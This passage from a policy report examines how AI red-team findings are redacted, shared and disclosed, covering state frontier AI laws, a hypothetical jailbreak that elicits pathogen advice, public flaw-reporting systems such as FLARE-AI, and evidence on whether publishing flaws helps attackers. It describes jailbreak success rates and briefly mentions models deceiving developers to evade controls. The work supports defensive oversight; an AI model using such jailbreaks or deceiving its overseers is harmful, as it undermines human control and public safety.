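5. The evaluators state whether any removal is material to their conclusions.
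6. The developer publishes a response that lists the recommendations it will adopt, with a timetable, and explains why it rejects any others.

The ban on removing unfavourable findings also makes favourable reports more believable. If developers could cut bad news, readers could not tell a report on a safe system from a heavily edited report on a dangerous one.

Readers can learn from the statement in the fifth step how much a removal matters. Suppose evaluators conclude that the bookshop's spoiler filter is weak, and the shop removes from their report the exact threshold at which the filter blocks a reply. The evaluators can say that the removal does not affect their conclusion, because the test results are still in the report. If the shop removed the test results too, the evaluators would have to say that their conclusion depended on evidence readers can't see, and readers would know to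 trust it less.

The phrase "commercially sensitive" is the weakest part of the rule, because almost any bad finding could drive away a company's customers. A narrower version might cover only information a rival could use to build a competing product. Some actual agreements have given developers much more freedom than this design would.

### Trusted recipients

Redaction rules govern what the public sees, while *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on who should see more. Under its scheme, developers would give governments information about how they build and use their models, including training data and computing power. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, including red-teaming results, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities.

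A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to join. To protect companies' reputations, some reports could go to developers and experts without the company's name, while governments with good enough security would see the name. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as they report in good faith.

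Kolt and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Information about a safeguard can also reveal how a model works, so it is not always clear whether a competitor should see it. Removing a company's name may not hide its identity, because readers may recognise the tests. So few companies build the most advanced models that readers may often guess correctly. They also worry that a duty to disclose discourages testing. To address this, they suggest legal protection for companies that report, which would reduce the fear of lawsuits but not of embarrassment.

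Somebody also has to decide who counts as trusted. For government bodies, Kolt and colleagues look for strong information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. Experts would need deep knowledge of a relevant field, a habit of looking for ways to exploit systems, and highly effective security of their own. Many university scientists would probably fail the security requirement because few have facilities for storing dangerous material, though letting them read it at the developer's office would help. The vetting is better left to somebody other than the developer, which could use it to exclude critics.

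The scheme has no separate provision for the public. It could work alongside the GovAI rules, but on its own it would leave most people relying on experts whose evidence they could not see.

### Delays, hashes and central release

Rules can also give different audiences the same information at different times. A developer might tell its engineers about a flaw immediately, warn other companies after a week, and tell the public after the fix or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Without the fixed date, a developer could keep the flaw secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair. But a fixed date works badly when repairs take years, as with the cryptography weaknesses, because many systems may still be exposed when it arrives.

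Delay also makes it harder to establish what a developer knew and when. A cryptographic hash function can help by turning a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct another file that matches it. A developer could write up a finding today, publish only the string, and release the file a year later. Anyone could then hash the file and compare the strings. A match would prove that the developer had that exact file when it published the string.

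The developer should add random characters to the file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess the wording of a short finding, compute the hash and see whether it matched. The method can't show that a finding is correct, or that the developer published a hash for every finding it withheld.

A central body, rather than each company, could decide what to release. New York is creating something similar for serious incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a state office will review developers' incident reports and may pass them to other government bodies. From 2028 it will also give the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. An office that sees every company's reports may notice a pattern that no single company could, and it has less reason than a developer to hide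 an embarrassing failure. But if the office is too cautious or understaffed, less information will reach everyone else.

Standard reporting formats can help people describe sensitive tests without revealing dangerous content. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one, called STREAM, for chemical and biological evaluations. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a biosecurity report should describe the evaluation methods, the size and skills of the red team, and how much the model added to what people could already do without AI. Developers could publish most of these details without the harmful answers, although a precise description of which task the model made easier might itself be dangerous.

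### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted a form of graded access. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and all three set a $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. Only California's law is in force. New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed that state's law in July.

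| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers publish | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary of each yearly audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report |
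| Large developers send the state, normally every three months | Summaries of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports and internal-use risk assessments | The same | The same, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers |

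A safety framework is a company's account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In all three states, developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

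Under these laws, a developer must give a reason for each redaction, so readers learn more about why material is missing than they would under the GovAI rule. But unlike the GovAI rule, the laws don't require anyone to say whether the missing material affects the conclusions. A good rule would require both.

The laws also cover only a small part of what red teams find. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A chatbot that encourages eating disorders would not meet this definition, even if it harmed many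 people one at a time.

Most red-team findings would not count as critical safety incidents either. That category mainly covers events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but only outside a test designed to elicit the deception. A red team could therefore discover an extremely dangerous weakness without anyone having to report it as an incident. The state would learn of it only if it appeared in one of the risk summaries.

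*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so a private auditor may see more than the government does.

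The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, including its own published framework, and does not have to judge whether the model is safe. The value of the audit therefore depends on what the company promised, and a developer that fears an audit has a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", and it is hard to prove that a company broke such a promise. The scores partly reflect the decision to hold AI companies to the standards of older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and companies may have revised their frameworks since.

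In the European Union, companies that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice give the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports. The July 2025 version of the Code requires them to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they receive, including trade secrets. The Code also generally requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

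### One finding, five audiences

In this invented example, a large developer called Harbour is preparing to release a model in California in spring 2027. Its red team finds that, when asked in a certain way, the model gives advice about a dangerous pathogen that it would normally withhold. This works in 14 of 50 attempts. Two specialists conclude that some of the answers would help a person with scientific training solve a problem that published sources do not solve. Harbour has already agreed to the following rules.

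| Audience | What it receives | When | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour's engineers and head of safety | Prompts, answers and success rates | The same day | The red team's biologists, if too many employees can open the answers |
| Outside evaluators working at Harbour | The same material, with no copies leaving the building | Within two days | Harbour, if it gives a specific reason |
| A government biosecurity agency | The method, success rates and specialists' assessment, with the answers available to read at Harbour | Within a week | Harbour's lawyers, over liability |
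| Other developers in a sharing scheme | The type of weakness, a safe way to test for it, and the fix | After two weeks | Harbour, over trade secrets; the agency, over misuse |
| The public | The existence of the problem, success rates before and after the fix, and any limits on the evidence | At release, with more in the evaluators' next quarterly report | Harbour, through the redaction rule; the evaluators, if it removes too much |

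Harbour's engineers normally record faults in a system that 900 employees can open, and the biologists object to putting the answers there. The head of safety moves the answers to a separate computer and gives four engineers access. Everyone else working on the fix sees only the prompts and whether each attempt succeeded.

The evaluators repeat the test and confirm the result. Harbour's lawyers then try to delay sending the agency the report, which might later appear in a lawsuit. The agreement allows them to request confidential treatment but not to miss the deadline, so the agency receives the report on the sixth day. The agency asks to see the answers, and one of its scientists reads them at Harbour's office.

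The other developers need to know whether their models have the same weakness. Harbour does not want to send them questions about a pathogen, so its red team finds a harmless topic that the model also refuses to discuss and shows that the same way of asking gets an answer. The agency checks the description and asks Harbour to remove one sentence that would reveal the pathogen. Eleven companies receive the warning without Harbour's name, and two find that their own models are vulnerable.

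After the fix, the attack works in 1 of 50 attempts. Harbour's managers accept the remaining risk, release the model and publish the success rates in its system card, with a statement that outside evaluators repeated the test. When the evaluators prepare their quarterly report, Harbour asks them to remove the description of how the model was asked and the original figure of 14 in 50. Removing the description is legitimate because it could help someone attack the model. Harbour argues that the figure is commercially sensitive, but the evaluators refuse to remove it because it is merely unfavourable. They publish it with a note that the description is missing and that this does not affect their conclusions.

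If the attack had still worked in 9 of 50 attempts and the managers had wanted to release the model anyway, the evaluators would have gone to the head of safety and then to the board. They could have gone to the agency only if their agreement allowed it or a whistleblower law protected them.

The state laws alone would have required Harbour to do very little of this. It would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, and to include any catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model in its next confidential summary to the state. The laws would not have required it to send the prompts to an evaluator or warn its competitors. The legal definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, so if the specialists had found the same advice in a textbook, Harbour could have argued that it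 had nothing to report.

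## Proposals to let the public and watchdog groups file reports

Harbour's rules began with a finding by its own red team. If a parent, journalist or campaign group had discovered the same weakness first, the rules would not have given them a contact or required anyone at Harbour to reply. Several researchers have proposed formal channels for reports from outsiders, and California and the European Union have opened some.

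### Three channels side by side

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed that the United States run three incident-reporting channels at once. In the mandatory channel, the law would require certain organisations to report certain incidents. In the voluntary channel, developers and other professionals could report incidents that the law doesn't cover. The citizen channel would be open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Citizen reports would also be voluntary, but the people filing them usually know less about the system and need a simpler form.

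All three channels would send reports to an independent body, such as a government agency or a professional association. Dixon and Frase object to companies being the only recipients of reports about their own products, because other people then learn little from the failures and can't hold the companies to account.

They argue that each channel fails by itself. A mandatory channel collects only the kinds of harm lawmakers thought to list, and some will be missing because developers usually train AI systems in controlled conditions that don't fully match real use. A voluntary channel gives companies little reason to report themselves. New York's hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events in a mandatory state system between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period, although it covered only the most serious events. Citizen reporting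 also has gaps. In 2024 only two databases were meant to cover every kind of AI incident, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Both relied on people sending in media reports, so they were likely to miss harm that no journalist had covered. They also classified harms differently, which made their records hard to combine.

Dixon and Frase therefore want one central authority to set minimum requirements for all three channels, which individual agencies could adapt. An independent board would investigate the most serious incidents, as the US transport safety board investigates crashes. They make a strong case against relying on voluntary reports, but offer less evidence for the citizen channel. Their main example is the US road-safety agency, which takes complaints from drivers on its website and uses them to detect defects.

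In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) preferred a single national hub, probably at NIST, that would take voluntary reports from companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public. Contributors could give their names to the hub's staff and stay anonymous to everyone else. Contributors who let others see a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data, which would be more useful to a company or research group than to a parent. Croxton and colleagues estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

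Dixon and Frase's proposed channels are for reporting incidents, so a volunteer who discovers that a model will write convincing letters from a fake bank would have no incident to report until someone sends such a letter.

### Flaw reports and protection for testers

A 2025 paper with 34 authors proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise the paper's argument that outsiders find flaws that developers' own teams miss, but often report them to only one of the affected companies or to none. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people either email the developer and hear no more about it, or post the flaw on social media to shame the company. Longpre says neither approach ensures a fix.

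The paper's first remedy is a standard flaw report. The reporter names the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and says which policies it violates. For a flaw in what a model writes, the report should also include how often the bad output appears, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. If a flaw shows up in 1% of attempts, an engineer who tries the prompt ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may reject a valid report.

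Testers also need protection, because companies' terms of service often forbid the tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Suspended users got no refunds and could quickly lose hundreds of dollars. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues drew these cases from their own experience and conversations with other researchers, so the cases don't show how common suspensions were.

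They asked companies to make two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, companies would not sue good-faith testers under US hacking and copyright laws, and would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. Under the second, a technical safe harbor, companies would not penalise testers' accounts, and would provide an appeals process and reinstate people suspended by mistake. In return, testers would stay within the agreed scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

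A company that decides what counts as good faith can withdraw protection from its critics, and in 2024 Meta and Anthropic both kept that decision for themselves. Under the proposal, protection would depend on what testers did rather than who they were, so a journalist or watchdog group could qualify without a university affiliation. To prevent account suspensions, universities or non-profits could vouch for testers in advance, though this would help academics more than members of the public working alone.

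A company's promise not to sue testers doesn't protect them from criminal prosecution. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but much AI testing concerns bias or harmful advice, not security. In some places, making an image generator produce certain material is also a crime in itself, whatever the tester's reason.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft, although its scope remained unclear. Anthropic announced a wider reward programme for safety flaws in August 2024, but Longpre and colleagues still described it as invitation-only in their 2026 paper on FLARE-AI. They also wrote that protection for good-faith researchers remained "essential", which suggests that the 2024 proposal had not become standard practice.

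The last part of the 2025 plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Its staff would receive flaw reports and forward them to everyone who could help with a fix, including developers, the companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. They would also decide when the public should learn of a sensitive flaw and consider requests for more time. The centre would be most useful for transferable flaws, since one report could warn many companies. But Longpre and Appel acknowledge that many products contain AI models the public doesn't know about, so the staff would struggle to list everyone who needs a warning.

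### FLARE-AI step by step

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is a first version of the standard report and the forwarding system. It provides no legal protection. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security agencies and child-safety groups, and compared 12 existing reporting systems.

Four of the twelve took reports about only one company's products. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a way to make reports public, and eight had some process for sharing them with other organisations, though not by default. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security rewards to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems. To identify the model, most forms asked only for its name, although developers said they also need to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another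 company's product. Only the forms from Google and CERT asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, information that recipients use to decide which reports to handle first.

Anyone can use FLARE-AI to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The process has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intent use it?
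- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The form stops people who answer yes to the last question and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Some of the experts consulted had suggested also accepting a sanitised report that named only the model and the type of problem. The published design blocks even a sanitised report, so the developer will not learn of the flaw through the form.

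The other two answers classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. Suppose the bookshop's customer, who asked for a quiz and learned who the murderer was, uses FLARE-AI. She reports harm but no bad intent, so she isn't asked about an attacker's methods and aims.

She then has to fill in six fields: an identifier for herself, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Depending on her answers, the form has 17 to 30 fields. She can add contact details, steps for reproducing the flaw, a session number that lets engineers find the conversation in their logs, her country, and files. If she doesn't know which model the shop uses, she can choose "unknown". She can also rate the harm to individuals and to society separately, because a chatbot that flatters people may do little harm to each user but a lot across millions.

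In the last step she downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The software preselects developers, security bodies and incident databases based on her answers. Recipients can load the file straight into their tracking systems. Access would also be graded, with developers receiving the full technical details and incident databases only the public information.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The demonstration version of their reporting system saves only part of that time, because only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly when it was released. For the rest, the person reporting the flaw would get a file and a list of places to send it.

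Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and the designers changed it in response. These testers don't represent the public well, because they already know what a useful report looks like. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Official channels open to the public

California and the EU run official channels, but each accepts only certain reports.

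| Channel | Who may file | Subject | Anonymous? | What the author hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's reporting portal | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | The law doesn't require a name | The law guarantees nothing |
| EU complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches of the AI Act by systems that the AI Office supervises directly | No | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit |
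| EU channel for downstream providers | Companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model | Breaches of the model developer's duties | No | The same |
| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Harmful practices and other breaches | Yes | Progress updates and follow-up questions |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) required the state's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Both groups can now file confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Few outsiders could answer the last item. The law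 also defines these incidents so narrowly that most people who discover a flaw would have nothing to report through the portal.

The law requires the office to review reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public, and it doesn't have to reply to anyone who files one. A large developer must give monthly updates to an employee who raises a serious danger through its internal process. State officials may pass reports of critical safety incidents to other agencies, which could act on them.

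The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Johnson (2025), writing for CalMatters, notes that it will be anonymised, so readers won't know which models were involved. It will also cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so a report from a member of the public that officials never open won't appear in the totals.

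The EU's tools take complaints about breaches of the law, so they don't cover a flaw that breaks no rule. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says this includes public interest organisations. The tool covers only systems that the AI Office supervises directly. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, these are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If a European bookshop's chatbot ran on another company's model, a customer would have to complain to a national authority.

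*Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* requires national authorities to take complaints into account but does not require any particular response. These authorities can obtain a provider's documents, data and source code, and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

The EU's complaints tool leaves a gap for red-teaming because it excludes the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties require developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers these duties, but only for companies that build on such a model. A watchdog group that suspects a developer of testing its model badly cannot report it through either channel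 unless the group also builds products on that model.

Companies that can use the downstream channel may hesitate because they have to give their names, and PPC Land reports that the company they complain about can see the file when it defends itself. A small company may not want to start a dispute with a supplier it depends on. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where officials can question and update people without learning their names, but only people with a professional connection to a provider can use it.

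The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, warned in 2024 that the country's AI regulation lacked an effective system for reporting incidents. It worried that the government might not learn about harm caused even by its own AI systems, such as people wrongly losing their benefits. According to Dixon and Frase, China's rules require AI companies to provide a way for the public to complain, but those complaints go to the companies.

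### Objections to public reporting

Critics expect a public channel to fill up with weak reports. Some users will report answers they simply dislike, and anyone can have a chatbot write a plausible report in seconds. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month, 20 of them serious, and its initial triage passes on 90% of the serious reports and 10% of the rest. The staff would read 116 reports closely instead of 1,000, but would miss two serious ones every month. Near-identical reports can be useful because they show how common a flaw is. Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI suggested grouping them by meaning, so that a small change of wording wouldn't create a new case.

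A competitor or someone with a grudge might also file false reports. The EU discourages this by requiring names, but that also discourages honest people who fear losing a job or a supplier. Croxton and colleagues' compromise, in which only the hub's staff know who filed a report, seems better. Requiring evidence that others can check also helps. It doesn't matter that a competitor reported a flaw if engineers can reproduce it, and the office has no reason to publish an accusation they can't reproduce.

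A more serious worry is that reports contain working attacks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, but it encourages people to send copies to many organisations, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. People filing reports can reduce the risk by sending the working prompt only to those who can fix the flaw or need to confirm it. Supporters point out that many people post such attacks on social media, where anyone can copy them.

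Companies may object that publishing reports could unfairly damage their reputations or reveal trade secrets. A false claim that a chatbot harmed a child could hurt a company badly and lead to a defamation suit. But an office can accept a report without publishing it, and can give the company time to respond before publishing. Editors at the AIAAIC Repository already assess the credibility of reports before adding them. Trade secrets are a smaller problem, because most members of the public know only what the product showed them. One exception is FLARE-AI's sample report, in which a researcher describes an attack that recovered part of the internal weights of OpenAI models. The developer should receive a report like that in full, with only an outline made public.

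California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a way for people to contact them, and some companies will say they already have inboxes for these reports. Developers should hear about flaws early, since they can fix them. But one company's inbox doesn't warn the others, and outsiders can't tell how many reports it receives or ignores. A public channel should therefore forward reports to developers and record the date, so that reporters don't have to choose between the public channel and the company's inbox.

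The objection that nothing will happen after people file reports is harder to answer. California's office can leave public reports unread, and EU officials promise complainants little more than a reference number. Such a channel may be worse than none if it attracts people who would otherwise have gone to a journalist. Supporters can reply that even unanswered reports may reveal a pattern, but somebody has to read them first. Croxton and colleagues want their hub's staff to have the power to follow up credible threats. A fixed disclosure date would also put pressure on companies, because whoever filed the report could publish after that date. Before opening a channel, a government should at least commit to reading every report and telling its author the result, and provide enough staff to do so.

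### Telling a new flaw from a known one

Someone reporting a flaw often most needs to know whether the developer already knew about it. Suppose the bookshop's customer sends in her quiz request after the shop announces its new filter, and the system card says only that the shop "strengthened its safeguards". She can't tell whether she has found a new weakness or used one of the 3 novels out of 40 for which the shop already knew the filter failed.

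A watchdog group's response to a flaw should depend on what the developer already knows. If the flaw is new, the group should tell the developer and allow time for a fix. If the developer has known about it for a year and done nothing, the group has evidence of neglect and a good reason to go public. If the developer believes it has already fixed the flaw, its engineers need to know that the fix failed. A group that can't tell these cases apart may accuse a company unfairly or wait for a fix that nobody is working on.

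A watchdog group could learn whether a flaw is already known without seeing the red team's prompts. The developer could publish a numbered list of known flaws, with the type of failure, the month of discovery, and whether the developer has fixed the flaw, is working on it or has accepted the risk. If even a short description would help attackers, the developer could leave the flaw off the list and answer individual reports instead, telling each reporter whether the flaw was new, known, thought to be fixed or impossible to reproduce, and when to expect the next update. The EU's whistleblower inbox already allows this kind of exchange with anonymous reporters, and the FLARE-AI design includes status updates.

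These answers could leak information, because somebody could send in guesses and learn from each reply of "known" that a weakness existed. The developer can limit this by answering only reports that include a working example, since anyone who submits one already has the attack.

Developers might also lie about whether they already knew of a reported flaw. To avoid paying a reward, a company could claim that it had already found the flaw, or to hide a long delay, it could claim that the flaw was new. Staff at a coordination centre could catch the first lie by checking the company's original file against a published hash, which would let them confirm the date without telling the reporter what the file contains. This check wouldn't catch the second lie, because the company could keep quiet about the earlier file. Outside evaluators with access to the company's internal records would have to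 compare a sample of public reports with what the red team had already found.

Once a group knows which flaws a developer claims to have fixed, it can test the claims itself. If the bookshop says it has fixed the flaw so that quiz requests reveal the endings of only 3 novels in 40, but the group's own requests still reveal the endings of 12, the group has good reason to doubt the fix and can show why using only its own prompts.

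## Whether publishing findings helps attackers more than defenders

Someone who discovers that a fix has failed still has to decide whether to publish the finding. Publishing gives more people the means to attack, but it can also push the developer to repair the flaw sooner, so the decision depends on which effect is larger.

The expected harm from a flaw is roughly the number of attacks per day multiplied by the number of days the flaw stays open. Suppose that one person a day uses a secret flaw in a chatbot, and the developer takes 90 days to fix it. That makes 90 attacks. If publication raises the rate to five a day, attackers reach the same total in 18 days, so publication does better only if the fix comes within 18 days. In general, publication reduces the number of attacks if

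r(published) × T(published) < r(secret) × T(secret)

where r is the number of attacks per day and T is the number of days the flaw stays open. If publication multiplies the rate by five, it has to cut the time to less than a fifth.

This calculation counts every attack equally, so 90 attacks that produce rude poems count as much as 90 that empty bank accounts. It also assumes a steady rate, although attacks usually surge after an announcement and then fade. If nobody can ever fix the flaw, publication only adds attacks, unless it persuades people to stop using the product or protect themselves otherwise. Secrecy leads to no additional attacks if nobody else would have discovered the flaw.

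### What happened with software flaws

Economists have measured how much disclosing flaws in ordinary software helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 decoy computers connected to the internet. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact these machines, so the researchers could treat traffic that matched a known attack as an attack. They followed 328 randomly chosen flaws through nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Only 44 attracted any attacks.

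Secret flaws attracted an average of 0.55 attacks per computer per day, published flaws without a patch 0.45, and patched flaws 0.07. These averages don't isolate the effect of publication, because the three groups contained different flaws. Arora and colleagues therefore compared the change in attacks on each newly published flaw with the change for flaws that stayed secret. By that measure, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. They considered a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws more reliable, and it put the increase at only 0.11.

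These figures roughly indicate how quickly a published flaw would need a fix. Adding 0.74 to the rate of 0.55 under secrecy multiplies it by about 2.3, so a flaw that would have stayed open for 90 days in secret would need a fix within about 38 days. Adding 0.11 allows about 75 days. A few heavily attacked flaws dominate the averages, so neither estimate is precise, but both are much more favourable to publication than the invented example of five attacks a day.

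Attackers also learn from the fix. When a company published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for flaws published without a patch. Attackers could study the patch to see what it changed, and many users were slow to install it. Downloaded software stays vulnerable on each computer until the owner updates it.

Publication seems to speed up patches. Arora, Telang and two others studied records from CERT and a public database of flaws, and concluded that companies release patches sooner when somebody discloses a flaw early, according to a later paper by Arora and colleagues. Telang and another colleague found that a company's market value falls when a flaw in its products becomes public, which gives companies a financial reason to hurry. In a theoretical paper, the same group favoured publishing after a deadline short enough to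 put pressure on the company, rather than immediately or never.

The largest of these studies, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared flaws that their discoverers announced to everyone with flaws that they first reported privately to the software's maker or a security company. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion alarms at 960 firms. When flaws were announced to everyone, the first attack came sooner, attacks spread faster, and they reached more of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner.

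In this study, the higher rate and the shorter time roughly cancelled out. Ransbotham and Mitra warn on the LSE's business blog against concluding that limited disclosure is better. They think attackers gave up earlier because defenders had protected themselves faster, although the alerts show when the attacks stopped but not why. The alerts also count attempts rather than damage, so full disclosure could do more harm with the same number of attempts if it spreads them over more firms. The first successful break-in at a firm probably does more damage than the tenth.

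*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, by Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, gives some further support for controlled disclosure. It examined two years of security alerts to assess markets that pay researchers for the flaws they find. Flaws disclosed through these markets led to fewer attempted attacks, and those attacks spread less widely. For software, telling the maker first and publishing after a deadline therefore seems to be the best policy, and publishing immediately seems moderately worse.

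### Why AI findings may be different

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing from software security, where publishing a flaw is usually thought to help defenders. Critics had often made that comparison after OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 text generator for fear of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that publishing a software flaw helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch completely removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less.

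AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

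Their main examples were tools that people could misuse, whereas a red team usually finds a fault in a particular product. Many red-team findings are therefore more like software bugs than the research they had in mind. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers also has an advantage over a maker of downloaded software, because it can change the chatbot for every user at once. How far their warning applies to red-teaming depends on whether the finding is a fault at all, whether the fixes work, whether the flaw affects other models, and whether developers can still reach the affected copies.

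#### Fixes are often partial

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. The paper adds that some problems in ordinary technology are just as hard to fix, including Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors. Engineers block known attacks and add other layers of protection to make new ones harder. For AI flaws of this kind, the paper suggests that developers may need more time before publication. A longer wait also delays the warning, so it helps only if someone can use the time to build protection.

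*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open-weight systems, whose trained models anyone can download, resist widely known ways of getting round their safeguards. The researchers gave each system 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, then repeated the requests using attacks drawn from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smallest systems, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

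Some developers may therefore have learned from published attacks. But Maple and colleagues suggest that a system may recognise the form of a known attack and refuse whatever the prompt asks for, even something harmless. Such a system would do well on old attacks without being safer against new ones. They also mention other possible causes, such as errors by the AI judges that graded the answers. They didn't test how the same systems would have performed if nobody had published the attacks, so the results can't show how much publication helped. They withheld their own prompts, partly to prevent misuse and partly so that developers couldn't train on the test, but they let authorised auditors and trusted researchers review the evidence.

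#### Attacks transfer, mostly downwards

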